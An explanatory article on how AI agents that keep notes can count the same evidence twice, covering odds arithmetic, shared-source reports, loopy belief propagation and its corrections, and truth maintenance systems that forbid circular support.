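# Counting the same evidence twice: how AI agents update linked beliefs

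## How one piece of evidence comes to be counted twice

In reasoning under uncertainty, double counting means giving evidence too much weight because it arrives by more than one route and the reasoner treats each arrival as independent. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) describes it as a long-standing failure of information fusion, the branch of engineering that combines reports from several sensors or observers into one estimate. Newsrooms guard against it with the two-source rule, which counts independent sources, not publications, as *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) points out.

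Counting evidence twice has become a practical problem for AI agents, programs built around a language model that carry out tasks over many steps, because many of them keep notes. An agent reads a document, writes down a conclusion, and days later reads that conclusion alongside new documents when it has to decide something else. Here, a belief is a sentence that an agent stores and acts on with some degree of confidence; the word implies nothing about inner experience. Beliefs can also support each other. If a firm is short of cash, it is probably paying its suppliers late, and if it is paying them late, it is probably short of cash. Both inferences are sound. But if evidence that the firm is short of cash makes an agent more confident that it is paying late, and the agent then treats that added confidence as new evidence of a cash shortage, it has counted the original evidence twice.

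### Odds and likelihood ratios

The arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.75 corresponds to odds of 3, or 3 to 1, and odds of 3 turn back into a probability as 3/(1 + 3). The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the number of times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Then

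posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds,

where "prior" means before the evidence and "posterior" means after it.

In *Bayesian Updating*, a set of MIT lecture notes, Orloff and Bloom (2014) work through the example of Marfan syndrome, a genetic disease of connective tissue that affects one person in 15,000. In their deliberately rough figures, 70% of people with the syndrome have at least one of a group of eye problems, compared with 7% of everyone else, a likelihood ratio of 10. About 90% of people with the syndrome can wrap a hand round the other wrist so that the thumb covers the little fingernail, compared with 10% of everyone else, a ratio of 9. Having both signs multiplies a patient's prior odds by 90. Because the disease is so rare, the resulting odds are still only about 6 in 1,000, but that may be enough to justify a test.

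Multiplying 10 by 9 is valid only if the two signs are independent given the claim. Among people with the syndrome, those with eye problems must show the wrist sign no more often than the rest, and the same must hold among people without it. This condition differs from plain independence. Two accurate reports about a firm will tend to agree because both follow the facts, and that agreement doesn't make the multiplication wrong. The multiplication is wrong when the reports agree more than the facts account for, as when both reporters heard the same rumour.

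Where the condition fails, the reasoner has to take the likelihood ratio of each new item given everything already counted. *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (Heckerman and Horvitz, 2013), written in 1986, illustrates this with an urn that holds either two black balls and a white one or two white balls and a black one. Balls are drawn without being put back, so the weight of a black second ball depends on the first draw. If the first ball is white, a black second ball doubles the odds that the urn is the mostly black one. If the first ball is black, a black second ball settles the matter, because a mostly white urn holds only one black ball.

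They criticized MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, for attaching one fixed number to each of its if-then rules regardless of which other rules had already fired. They report that when several pieces of evidence bear on one hypothesis, a fixed number is correct only if the evidence is conditionally independent both given the hypothesis and given its negation, which is rare in practice.

Double counting is not a problem in deductive logic, which may be why it is easy to overlook. Proving a theorem a second time doesn't make it any truer. Pearl (1988), in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, observes that a logical system can work out how a new fact affects neighbouring sentences, store the results, move on to the neighbours of those sentences and never return. Under uncertainty, this procedure requires restrictive assumptions of independence, and so does absorbing evidence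 one item at a time, which is how a note-keeping agent works.

### A copy, a shared source and a loop

Suppose an agent gives belief A, "the firm is short of cash", a probability of 0.50, or odds of 1. A report arrives that favours A by 3 to 1, which raises the odds to 3 and the probability to 0.75. The agent can end up counting this report again in three ways.

The simplest case is an exact copy. The agent reads the same text on a second website, multiplies its odds by 3 again, and reaches odds of 9, or a probability of 0.90. A third copy raises the odds to 27, or a probability of 0.96. The right likelihood ratio for a copy is 1. If the second website reprints whatever the first one runs, it would have reprinted the text whether or not the firm had any cash.

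Two reports that share a source are a harder case, because the second may add some evidence. Suppose two journalists both rely on one analyst to tell them whether a firm is short of cash. The analyst is right three times in four, whether or not the firm is short of cash, and each journalist passes on the verdict correctly nine times in ten, with independent errors. A single story that the firm is short of cash then has a probability of 0.70 if the claim is true and 0.30 if it is false, a ratio of 2.33. Two such stories have probabilities of 0.61 and 0.21, a ratio of 2.90, so an agent that starts with a confidence of 0.50 should move to 0.74. If it treats the stories as independent, it multiplies 2.33 by itself, gets 5.44, and moves to 0.84. The second story adds a little evidence because it makes a misquotation less likely, but no number of such stories can raise the ratio above 3, the ratio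 for the analyst's verdict itself.

Dependence therefore comes in degrees. In a model of this kind, Shao and colleagues calculate that three agreeing reports from one source are worth 3 independent reports when the correlation between their errors is 0, 1.70 when it is 0.3, 1.27 when it is 0.6, and 1 when it is 1. In a large group, even a weak correlation greatly reduces the number of independent reports the group is worth. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten language-model judges with an average error correlation of about 0.2 are worth 3.51 independent ones.

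A support loop needs no second report at all. Add belief B, "the firm is paying suppliers late", with a probability of 0.8 if A is true and 0.2 if it is not. Before the report B stood at 0.50. With A at 0.75 it should stand at

0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65.

Nothing has gone wrong yet, since 0.75 and 0.65 are both correct consequences of the one report. Now the agent returns to A, notices that B has risen to 0.65, and takes this for a fresh if uncertain sighting of late payment, one that favours B by 0.65 to 0.35. To see what a real sighting of that strength would do for A, the agent weighs the two possibilities for B:

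- if A is true: 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59
- if A is false: 0.2 × 0.65 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.41

The ratio is 0.59/0.41, or 1.44, which raises the odds on A from 3 to 4.32 and its probability to 0.81. The higher probability of A in turn raises the probability of B to 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.19 = 0.69, and the agent can then use B to update A again.

| Pass | Confidence in B | Ratio wrongly applied to A | Confidence in A |
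|---|---|---|---|
| Report only | 0.65 | none | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 1.44 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 1.58 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 1.73 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.87 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 1.98 | 0.98 |

With repeated passes, the agent's confidence in A keeps rising toward certainty. As A approaches 1, B approaches 0.8 and the ratio approaches 2.125, so each further pass more than doubles the odds. An agent that had established that the firm was paying late would be justified in using a ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, which takes A to odds of 12, or a probability of 0.92. Three passes round the loop produce the same confidence without any new evidence.

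The loop strengthens whatever the report suggests, whether or not it is true. If the report had pointed the other way by the same margin, the agent's confidence in A would have fallen towards zero just as steadily. This harms calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the statements are true. If the prior and the report's ratio are right, one in four firms that get such a report has plenty of cash, but the looping agent ends up nearly certain of A for all four.

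In this example B has no evidence of its own, so A should stay at 0.75. B should raise confidence in A only when B gains separate evidence. Suppose a supplier's e-mail turns up that favours B by 3 to 1. By the same calculation as before, it favours A by a ratio of 0.65/0.35, or 1.86, and should raise A to 0.85. An agent that had cut the link from B to A would ignore the e-mail and leave A at 0.75. An agent that fed B's whole confidence back would raise A to 0.88 on the first pass and keep raising it. To get the correct answer, an agent must separate the part of B's confidence that came from the e-mail from the part that came from A, and return only the first part to A. Message-passing algorithms do this automatically when two beliefs directly support each other, but they need the links and the numbers written down.

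### Why written beliefs make it easy

Notes in ordinary language seldom supply either. Someone who reads "the firm is probably paying its suppliers late" can't tell that its author inferred it from a cash shortage. When the agent later asks whether the firm is short of cash, a search of its notes will tend to bring up that sentence, because the subject matches. A good search tool makes this worse, since it is better at finding conclusions that resemble the question they came from.

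Rewording removes the most obvious clue that two texts share an origin. Metales and colleagues tested a standard detector of near-identical text on 200 news articles. It linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the versions that any of three language models had rewritten with the facts intact. An agent that summarises what it reads before storing it rewrites the text in this way every time, and an agent that summarises that summary rewrites it again. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) adds that recirculation can also change how well established a claim appears. For example, a connection that one agent only inferred can come back as a verified conclusion.

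An agent cannot tell from a stored confidence alone whether it counted the same evidence twice. It can reach 0.90 by reading two independent reports of 3 to 1, in which case the figure is exactly right, or by reading one such report twice, in which case it is badly wrong. Many notes contain only words such as "likely" or "well supported", which are even less informative. To tell the cases apart, the agent needs the statement's lineage (many papers call this provenance), which is a record of the sources and earlier beliefs from which it derived the statement.

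Knowing the lineage of evidence may not be enough to prevent double counting, judging by how people behave when they know it. Economists call the human version of this error "correlation neglect", and Enke and Zimmermann (2019) measured it in the laboratory in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*. Subjects used computer-generated estimates to guess, for money, the number of items in an imaginary container. Four devices, A to D, produced independent estimates of equal quality. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw A's estimate and the reports of three intermediaries, each of which had averaged A's estimate with that of B, C or D.

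In one round the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. The originals are easy to recover. If 10.5 is the average of 12 and another estimate, that estimate is 9. Both groups therefore had the same information, and both should have answered 7.75, the average of the originals. Averaging the visible numbers gives 9.88, because A's 12 is included in all four.

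The subjects knew how the intermediaries worked, because Enke and Zimmermann gave them a diagram and let nobody begin without correctly computing what an intermediary would report. The median subject still scored 0.68 on a scale where 0 is the correct answer and 1 is complete neglect of the overlap. The median was 0.05 in the group that saw the four estimates directly, and each group had 47 people. According to the paper's appendix, tripling the stakes left the median at 0.65, and subjects did no better in later rounds than in earlier ones. The median fell to zero in a simpler version of the task. Enke and Zimmermann conclude that most participants could do the sums but failed to notice the overlap and think it through once the problem was moderately complex. Drawing their attention to the underlying independent estimates had a large effect.

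An agent with thousands of linked notes faces a much larger version of that problem, usually without the diagram. When support comes back to a belief, which part should the agent ignore, and what records does it need to identify that part?

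## Belief propagation on networks with loops

Judea Pearl was designing a way for many small processors to update linked hypotheses without a central supervisor when he asked, in *Reverend Bayes on Inference Engines* (1982), what would stop two linked beliefs from raising each other for ever. His solution, now called belief propagation, runs on a network whose nodes are uncertain claims and whose links record how strongly neighbouring claims tend to go together. Each node exchanges short messages only with its neighbours, yet on a network without loops the final probabilities are exactly the ones that Bayes' rule gives.

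### What a message contains

Pearl used one rule for messages from cause to effect and another for messages from effect to cause. Weiss (1997), in *Belief Propagation and Revision in Networks with Loops*, gives an equivalent version that treats both directions alike. For a claim that is either true or false, a message is a pair of numbers, one for each possibility, and only their ratio matters. The message from node X to node Y takes three steps:

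1. Multiply X's own evidence by every message that has reached X, except the one from Y.
2. Use the link between X and Y to turn the result into odds on Y.
3. Rescale the two numbers so that they add up to 1.

To find the probability of X itself, the algorithm multiplies X's own evidence by all the incoming messages, this time including Y's.

The exception in step 1 fixes the two-belief loop. With the same 0.8-to-0.2 link between A (the firm is short of cash) and B (it is paying suppliers late), and the same report on A, the message from A to B is 0.65 to 0.35. B's reply must leave out whatever came from A. B has no other evidence, so the reply is 0.5 to 0.5 and A stays at 0.75. If the supplier's e-mail then arrives, the reply reflects only the e-mail, and A rises to the correct 0.85.

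In Pearl's original version, a parent node sends the same full probability to all its children, and each child divides out its own last contribution so that it doesn't count that evidence twice. Pearl illustrates this with tokens. A node that absorbs a token sends new ones along all its links except the one the token arrived on. In his example of a small binary tree, the last token disappears after six rounds.

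Belief propagation is exact on a tree because cutting any link splits the tree into two separate parts, so a message crossing that link carries evidence from only one of them. Messages that reach a node from different neighbours therefore never share a source. They are independent given the node's state, so multiplying them is valid. New evidence needs a single pass through the network, which takes a number of steps equal to the length of the longest path.

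### Adding a third belief

Now add C, "the firm is looking for an emergency loan", and link it to both A and B, so the three form a triangle. Every link again favours agreement by 0.8 to 0.2. The only evidence is still the one report on A.

We can get the exact answer by listing the combinations. Before we include the report, each combination's weight is the product of its three link weights.

| | B and C true | Only B true | Only C true | Neither true | Total |
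|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A true | 0.512 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.608 |
| A false | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.512 | 0.608 |

The totals are equal, so the links by themselves favour neither answer. The report multiplies the first total by 3, which gives A odds of 3 to 1 and a probability of 0.75. In the same table, B and C each have a probability of 0.70.

Message passing gives a different result. The message from A to B is 0.65 to 0.35, as before. B passes on to C a message of

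0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59, against 0.41,

and C passes on to A a message of

0.8 × 0.59 + 0.2 × 0.41 = 0.554, against 0.446.

That is a ratio of 1.24 in favour of A, all of it from A's own report. Step 1 did not remove it, because C left out only the message that came directly from A, and this one came through B. A second copy goes round the triangle in the opposite direction and also returns at 1.24, so after one lap A has odds of 3 × 1.24 × 1.24, or 4.63, a probability of 0.82. On the second lap the outgoing messages include what came back on the first, so the returning ratio rises to 1.28. It reaches 1.29 on the third lap and stays there. A settles at odds of 5, a probability of 0.83, and B and C settle at a probability of 0.76.

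This failure is much milder than the one in the previous section, where the agent multiplied its odds again on every pass until it was nearly certain. In belief propagation, each new message from C replaces the last one, and each link weakens the messages that pass through it. A link of 0.8 to 0.2 shrinks a probability's distance from 0.5 to six tenths of what it was, so three such links in a row shrink it to about a fifth (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6).

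The size of the error therefore depends on how long the loop is and how strong its links are. The exact answer for A is 0.75 in every row below.

| Beliefs in the loop | Weight on agreement | Where A settles |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Long loops of weak links do little harm. Three beliefs that nearly restate one another are almost as bad as the naive method.

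### What a single loop gets right

Weiss explains the error by unrolling the loop into a long chain in which A, B and C repeat in both directions. Each copy of A has its own copy of the report. Belief propagation is exact on a chain because a chain has no loops. After any number of steps, the messages reaching a node in the loop are the same as those reaching its counterpart in a chain of suitable length. The 0.83 is therefore correct for a chain of linked firms in which each copy of A has received a separate report.

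All the evidence in the loop recurs along the chain about equally often. Weiss proves that, as a result, belief propagation on a single loop always puts the probability of a true-or-false claim on the correct side of 0.5, though with the wrong confidence. An agent can therefore rely on the result to decide whether A is more likely true than false. But if the agent acts whenever its confidence passes 0.80, it would act here when it should wait, because its confidence in A is 0.83 and the correct probability is 0.75.

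The error also leaves a trace that a node can measure. One lap changes a message in the same way as multiplication by a fixed 2 × 2 matrix, and the two eigenvalues of that matrix, λ₁ (the larger) and λ₂, determine both how fast the messages settle and how wrong they are:

exact probability = loopy probability − λ₂/(λ₁ + λ₂) × (2 × loopy probability − 1).

Weiss's memo prints the correction with a plus sign, but his derivation requires a minus. In the triangle, the eigenvalues are 0.532 and 0.076. Their ratio is about one seventh, and each change in the returning message is indeed about a seventh of the change before it. From these changes, a node can calculate that λ₂/(λ₁ + λ₂) is one eighth, then subtract an eighth of 0.667 from 0.834 to get 0.75. The same correction takes B from 0.76 to 0.70.

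Loopy propagation can put a belief on the wrong side of 0.5 if the belief is attached to the loop but not part of it. Suppose A has a fourth neighbour, D, "the firm will miss its next payroll", with the usual 0.8-to-0.2 link and separate evidence of 2 to 1 against it. The exact probability of D is 0.48, but loopy propagation gives 0.52 because it overcounts the report inside the loop and counts D's own evidence only once. Weiss found the same kind of reversal in a seven-node simulation. If the nodes on the loop also correct their outgoing messages, the probabilities become exact throughout the network.

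The guarantee about ranking also doesn't hold when a node has three or more possible values. In that case, the error is small only if the messages converge quickly. But Weiss proves that a variant of the algorithm, which looks for the single most probable combination of values, finds the right combination on one loop if it converges, however many values each node has.

### Loops that weaken evidence

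One would expect counting a report twice to cause overconfidence, and Weiss's simulations showed that it did. But Bolt and van der Gaag (2006), in *Decisiveness in Loopy Propagation*, show that a loop can also leave a belief with too little confidence. They study Bayesian networks, whose links are arrows from causes to effects, and distinguish two errors that people tend to lump together under the word "loopy".

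A convergence error occurs where two arrows of a loop meet. The algorithm combines messages from a node's parents as if the parents were independent, and in a loop they may not be. This is the same mistake as treating two journalists who rely on the same analyst as separate sources. In Bolt and van der Gaag's example network, A influences B, and both influence C. Before any evidence arrives, the exact probability of C is 0.44, but treating A and B as independent gives 0.33. The error occurs even though no message has travelled around the loop.

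A cycling error occurs when messages travel around a loop repeatedly and a node counts old information as new. In these networks, it can arise only when there is evidence about the node where the arrows meet, or about a node further downstream, because without that evidence information doesn't flow back up the arrows and complete the loop. The error affects every node on the loop.

Cycling can leave a belief too close to 0.5 or too far from it. Suppose that, in the triangle, firms which pay their suppliers late mostly do so instead of borrowing, so that the link between B and C now favours disagreement by 0.8 to 0.2. The exact answer for A is still 0.75. But the report on A now raises B, which lowers C, which counts against A. The message returns to A at less than 1, so A settles at 0.67, too close to 0.5. In Bolt and van der Gaag's example, one observation also leaves a belief too close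 to 0.5, at 0.17 when the exact answer is 0.09. The opposite observation leaves it too far from 0.5, at 0.28 when the exact answer is 0.36.

Each influence around a loop is either positive or negative. If the product of these signs is positive, the loop produces overconfidence; if it is negative, the loop produces underconfidence, and the probabilities swing back and forth as they approach their final values. Bolt and van der Gaag prove this for true-or-false claims on loops that share no nodes with other loops, and they note that a full analysis of overlapping loops is much more complicated.

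### Networks with many loops

Pearl warned in 1988 that messages in a network with loops might circulate indefinitely or settle on the wrong probabilities. Engineers nevertheless turned out to be using belief propagation on such networks to decode turbo codes, a very successful family of error-correcting codes. The decoder already worked when researchers showed that it was equivalent to loopy belief propagation. A decoder only has to pick the more probable value of each bit, so it can work even if it exaggerates how much more probable that value is.

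*Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference* (Murphy, Weiss and Jordan, 2013; first presented in 1999) tested whether the success extended beyond codes. It did on three networks: a layered one of the kind used in image analysis, a small artificial network of diseases and symptoms, and ALARM, which medical experts built for monitoring patients in intensive care. The algorithm always converged, after an average of about 9 to 15 rounds depending on the network, and its probabilities stayed close to the exact ones.

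The fourth network, QMR-DT, links about 600 diseases to about 4,000 findings. Murphy and colleagues had exact answers for four patient cases, and the algorithm converged on none of them. Nearly every probability flipped between two quite different values, and the average of the two was often far from the exact answer. This seems to be partly because the diseases were rare, typically with prior probabilities of around one in a thousand. When the researchers replaced those priors with random numbers between 0 and 1, all four cases converged and the answers were good. Damping, which mixes each new message with the previous one, stopped most of the oscillation, but in several cases the algorithm then settled on badly wrong probabilities. Oscillation is therefore a useful warning of unreliable results, and suppressing it can remove that warning without correcting the errors.

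An idea from physics partly explains why the algorithm does as well as it does. Any candidate set of probabilities has a score, called a free energy, that is lowest for the exact answer. Calculating that score is as hard as the original problem. The Bethe free energy is an approximation that takes less computation because it treats the network as though it were a tree. For a chain from A to B to C, it multiplies a table for A and B by a table for B and C, then divides by the probability of B, because B appears in both. Such divisions remove all of the double counting on a tree but only some of it on a loop.

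Earlier work had connected the fixed points of loopy propagation to places where the Bethe free energy is flat. *Stable Fixed Points of Loopy Belief Propagation Are Minima of the Bethe Free Energy* (Heskes, 2002) proves that every stable fixed point is a local minimum. The algorithm therefore moves towards an answer that is at least locally the best as measured by the Bethe free energy, which approximates the right standard.

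That assurance is limited. The Bethe free energy may have several minima, and it doesn't bound the true free energy, so it gives no limit on the error. The algorithm also doesn't converge to every minimum. Heskes gives an example with only four nodes in which loopy propagation keeps cycling even with heavy damping, while a slower method finds a minimum that the ordinary algorithm moves away from. A minimum can also be wrong even when it is the only one, as it is in a network with a single loop. In the triangle, the only minimum lies at the incorrect value of 0.83.

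### Repairs and what they cost

The most reliable repair is to remove the loop by merging nodes. Merging B and C into one node with four states (both true, only B, only C, neither) turns the triangle into two nodes joined by one link. The message from the merged node back to A is then 0.608 to 0.608, the two totals in the table above, and A stays at 0.75. *Probability Propagation* (Shafer and Shenoy, 1990) describes this kind of message passing between groups of variables arranged in a tree, usually called a junction tree.

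Large groups take a lot of computation. A group of 10 true-or-false beliefs has 1,024 states, and a group of 20 has more than a million. The groups can stay small in a sparsely linked network but not in a densely linked one. Murphy and colleagues note that calculating exact probabilities on an arbitrary network is NP-hard, as is approximating them to a guaranteed accuracy, which means that no known method for either stays fast in the worst case.

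Another repair is to tag each message with its origin, but a tag is not enough when a message mixes old evidence with new. In the triangle, C's message carries a tag showing that it derives from the report on A, so A's update omits it. Suppose C also has a separate 3-to-1 report of its own. Omitting C's message then keeps A at 0.75, while including all of it, with the loop running as before, raises A to 0.93. The exact answer is 0.87, and reaching it requires knowing how much of the message came from each source, which a bare tag doesn't show.

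Langevin, Valtorta and Bloemeke met this difficulty in systems where each software agent has its own Bayesian network and sends others its probabilities for the variables they share. They call the resulting double counts "rumors" and prevent them by extending the messages to include joint probabilities, which show how variables depend on one another. Tables of these probabilities grow in the same way as merged nodes. The economics paper *Learning in Local Networks* describes a different limit. People can reach correct beliefs if every item of information is labelled with its source and the time it was received, and if everyone knows the whole network, but in practice most people know only their own neighbourhood.

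Bouttier, Jardri and Denève (2024), in *Circular Belief Propagation for Approximate Probabilistic Inference*, leave the loops in place and try to cancel their effect. Their method works with log-odds, so that multiplying evidence becomes adding it, and has two main adjustable constants:

belief at X = κ × (X's own evidence + all incoming messages)

message from X to Y = f(belief at X − α × message from Y to X)

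Here f is the weakening effect of the link. When α and κ are both 1, this is ordinary belief propagation, in which X subtracts exactly what came from Y. A larger α subtracts more, to account for what Y sent that also reached X by indirect routes. A κ below 1 scales down beliefs that the loops have inflated. In the triangle, an α of about 1.31 and a κ of about 0.95 bring A back to 0.75 and B to 0.70. The same constants also give A the correct value of 0.87 in the case of the separate report on C.

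Bouttier and colleagues tested Circular Belief Propagation on random networks of nine nodes. They varied the probability that any two nodes were linked, and used 30 sets of link strengths at each probability. Ordinary belief propagation did fairly well at a probability of 0.2 but very badly from 0.3 upwards, because it failed to converge on at least some of the networks. Circular Belief Propagation stayed close to the exact answers even when every node was linked to every other. Loop-Corrected Belief Propagation, a more elaborate algorithm, was more accurate overall, though the two were comparable on dense networks.

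The constants have to be trained. The more accurate method tunes them against exact answers, which are available only for small or sparse networks. The alternative feeds the network pure noise and adjusts the constants until the messages a node sends are uncorrelated with those it receives. This works at any size (it has been applied to a network of 784 fully connected nodes) but gives less accurate results. With both methods, the constants fit only one set of links and strengths, so an agent that adds notes and links every day would have to keep retuning them.

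### Loops in a social network

The same group used ordinary belief propagation to model people exchanging opinions. In *A normative approach to radicalization in social networks* (Bouttier, Leclercq and colleagues, 2024), each simulated person tells each friend everything they believe about a yes-or-no question, minus what that friend contributed. This is more careful than most conversation, and it would be exactly right if each person's friends were connected to one another only through that person.

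The researchers first gave 200 simulated people evidence that was pure noise, with no tendency to favour either answer. A typical item would move someone's belief from 0.50 to about 0.55. After 100 rounds of messages, most of the population was at least 99% confident. In some runs everyone agreed, and in others two camps formed with opposite views. To check whether this confidence was justified, the researchers compared it with that of an imaginary observer who adds up all the evidence given to everybody. No rational member of the network could be more confident than this observer, but most members were more confident.

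Each person's confidence rose almost in proportion to their number of connections. Opposing camps were most common where people's connections were mostly local, in tight clusters with few links between them. The pattern held on two real friendship networks, from Facebook (3,959 people) and Twitter (81,306 people), where the best-connected people became the most extreme.

When the researchers gave only a small share of the population evidence that did favour one answer, the split between choices and confidence reappeared. In a 200-person network with many long-range links, about as many people chose the right answer as the imaginary observer would predict. With fewer such links, the choices were less accurate too, so Weiss's guarantee for a single loop doesn't extend to a network with many loops. In both networks, people who chose wrongly were as extreme in their confidence as those who chose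 rightly. Additional evidence changed how many people chose each answer, but it didn't make those who chose wrongly any less sure.

Circular Belief Propagation, tuned on noise, removed most of this effect. Beliefs stayed moderate when the evidence was uninformative. As real evidence accumulated, people who were right grew more confident and people who were wrong grew less confident. On the Facebook and Twitter network structures, more people also chose correctly.

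These results describe an algorithm and involve no human subjects. The simulated people trust all their friends, influence each other equally in both directions and discuss a single question until nothing changes. The researchers acknowledge that the model leaves out a good deal about real people. It more closely describes software agents that pool their confidence under a fixed rule. The results suggest that even a rule against repeating someone's own information back to them gives little protection against double counting in a densely connected group.

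### Links without numbers

All these calculations need a numerical strength for every link, but an agent's notes are more likely to contain a sentence such as "firms that pay late are usually short of cash". The triangle inflates A from 0.75 to 0.83 if "usually" means 0.80, and to 0.98 if it means 0.95. An agent that can't tell which was meant can't set α and κ. It can't use Weiss's correction either, which requires measuring how quickly small changes die away, because a belief marked "likely" will probably still be marked "likely" after the next lap.

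The direction of the error is easier to work out, because Bolt and van der Gaag's rule uses only the signs of the influences, and a sentence usually makes clear whether one claim counts for or against another. An agent that finds three notes supporting each other can conclude that updating around the loop will make it overconfident, even if it can't calculate by how much. It can also expect the largest error where the loop is short and the notes say nearly the same thing, as often happens when an agent summarises its own summaries.

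Pearl's rule of leaving out the recipient's own contribution doesn't require probabilities either. It does require a record of what each belief came from, and in loops of three or more beliefs that record has to go back further than the last neighbour. If C came from B and B came from A, the agent must be able to trace C back to A before using C to update A.

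## Truth maintenance systems and the ban on circular support

Since the 1970s, programs called truth maintenance systems have stored each conclusion with the reasons for it, so that when a reason fails, the program can find every conclusion that depended on it. *Truth Maintenance* (McAllester, 1990) traces the general-purpose version to Jon Doyle's master's thesis at MIT. These systems don't use probabilities; they either accept a belief or don't, and they don't accept one whose support leads only back to itself.

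### Nodes, justifications and labels

In *A Truth Maintenance System*, Doyle (1979) divided reasoning between a problem solver, which draws inferences, and a truth maintenance system, which records them and works out which beliefs are currently accepted. Each belief has a node labelled IN (accepted) or OUT (not accepted). OUT doesn't mean that the system accepts the opposite.

Each recorded inference is a justification, which consists of a conclusion and two lists of nodes, an in-list and an out-list. It is valid when everything on its in-list is IN and everything on its out-list is OUT. A node needs only one valid justification to be IN. The out-list allows for defaults. For example, the justification for "the firm is short of cash" might have the report on its in-list and "the newspaper has retracted the report" on its out-list. The justification then holds until a retraction appears.

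Take the two beliefs from the earlier example, A (the firm is short of cash) and B (it is paying suppliers late), with three justifications:

- the report supports A
- B supports A
- A supports B

While the report stands, A and B are both IN. If the report is withdrawn and the system checks only whether each belief still has a valid justification, it keeps both beliefs, although no evidence for either remains. A still has a valid justification because B is IN, and B has one because A is IN.

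Doyle's requirement of well-founded support rules this out. In *The Ins and Outs of Reason Maintenance*, Doyle (1983) formally requires every accepted belief to have a finite argument that starts from the system's premises and uses at each step only what earlier steps have established. Without the report, an argument for A would have to start from B and vice versa, so neither argument can begin.

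### The labelling procedure

The lecture slide *Truth-Maintenance Procedure* sets out what happens when the problem solver adds a justification. Much the same steps work when it removes one:

1. Add or remove the justification.
2. List the node it supports and all the nodes that depend on that node, directly or indirectly. Erase their labels.
3. Look for a listed node with a justification that is valid on the labels that remain. Label that node IN, and repeat, because each new label may complete another justification.
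4. When no further node qualifies, label the rest OUT.
5. If a node that stands for a contradiction is now IN, search for an assumption to give up.

When the report is withdrawn, step 2 erases the labels on A, B and the report. In step 3, the report has no justification left. A could be labelled IN only through the report or B, and B only through A, but none of the three has a label. Step 4 therefore labels them all OUT. The naive check went wrong because it tested A while B still had its old label.

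Now suppose the supplier's e-mail also supports B. The e-mail doesn't depend on the report, so it keeps its label. Step 3 labels B IN because of the e-mail, then labels A IN because of B.

Out-lists can make the procedure harder, because a node may depend on another node being OUT before the system has settled that second node's label. The system may then have to try one label and revise it.

Doyle proves that a set of beliefs is acceptable exactly when it can be built up in levels from the premises. With the report as the only evidence, the report is at level 0, A at level 1 and B at level 2. This resembles foundationalism, the philosophical view that justified beliefs rest on beliefs that need no support from others. But a premise need not be true, and if the report is false, everything built on it is still IN. Doyle came to prefer the name "reason maintenance" as less deceptive, because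 the system checks only that its beliefs fit the recorded justifications.

### Levels in logic programs

Logic programs have the same problem, because their rules can also refer to each other in a circle. A rule might be "conclude A if B, and not D", where "not D" means the program has no grounds for D. A program is stratified if its claims can be arranged in levels so that each rule's conclusion is at least as high as every claim the rule uses without "not", and higher than every claim it uses with "not".

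Stratification in this sense forbids only loops that pass through "not". A and B can still support each other, since they can share a level. Mutual support does no harm because the program starts at the lowest level with nothing accepted, adds only what the rules require until nothing changes, and then moves up. If the only rules are "A if B" and "B if A", neither ever applies.

A loop through "not" needs different treatment. Suppose an agent assumes that the firm is short of cash unless it is paying late by choice, and that it is paying late by choice unless it is short of cash. These two rules cannot be arranged in levels, and there are two standard ways to interpret a program that contains them.

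Stable-model semantics tests a guessed set of conclusions by using it to decide every "not", then rederiving everything else with no conclusions assumed at the start. If the result is the same set, that set is a stable model. The example has two stable models, one in which the firm is short of cash and one in which it is paying late by choice. Some programs have none, such as the one whose only rule is "conclude A if not A".

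Well-founded semantics gives one answer for every program but can leave claims undecided, as it does with both explanations here. It also rejects any group of claims whose remaining rules all depend on members of the group, so it rejects A and B once the report is removed. Stable-model semantics rejects them too, because recomputing from nothing produces neither. The two methods always agree on stratified programs.

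Apart from contradictions and some special justifications, Doyle's acceptable labellings correspond to stable models, so a set of beliefs may have several acceptable labellings or none. Deciding whether a logic program has a stable model is NP-complete, whereas computing its well-founded model takes only polynomial time. Well-founded semantics seems better suited to an agent's notes, since choosing one stable model over another commits the agent to an explanation that no evidence favours over its rival.

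### Labels that list assumptions

Doyle's system works with one set of assumptions at a time. It has to remove the report and relabel the nodes to determine which beliefs would survive without it. De Kleer's system, described in *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986), avoids this by storing with each belief every minimal set of assumptions from which it follows. He calls each set an environment and the collection the belief's label.

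To apply a justification, the system takes one environment for each belief on its list and merges them. It does this for every possible combination and adds the results to the conclusion's label. It then deletes any environment that contains a smaller one, since the smaller one is enough, and any that contains a known contradiction, which de Kleer calls a nogood. If the report conflicts with the firm's accounts, for example, the system can keep the consequences of each but won't draw conclusions that need both.

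If r is the assumption that the report is reliable, then A and B both have the label {r}. The link from B back to A yields {r} again, so the loop doesn't change A's label. Adding e, the assumption that the e-mail is reliable, gives both beliefs two environments, {r} and {e}. To check whether A would still hold without the report, the system only has to look for an environment that doesn't contain r.

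These labels also expose a shared source. Return to the two journalists who relied on one analyst, and let a be the assumption that the analyst is right, while j₁ and j₂ are the assumptions that the two journalists quoted the analyst correctly. The environments for A are

{a, j₁} and {a, j₂}.

Because a appears in both environments, A has no support independent of the analyst. If each journalist had used a different analyst, the environments would have shared nothing. Doyle's system would record two valid justifications in either case, and a program would have to trace them back to tell the cases apart.

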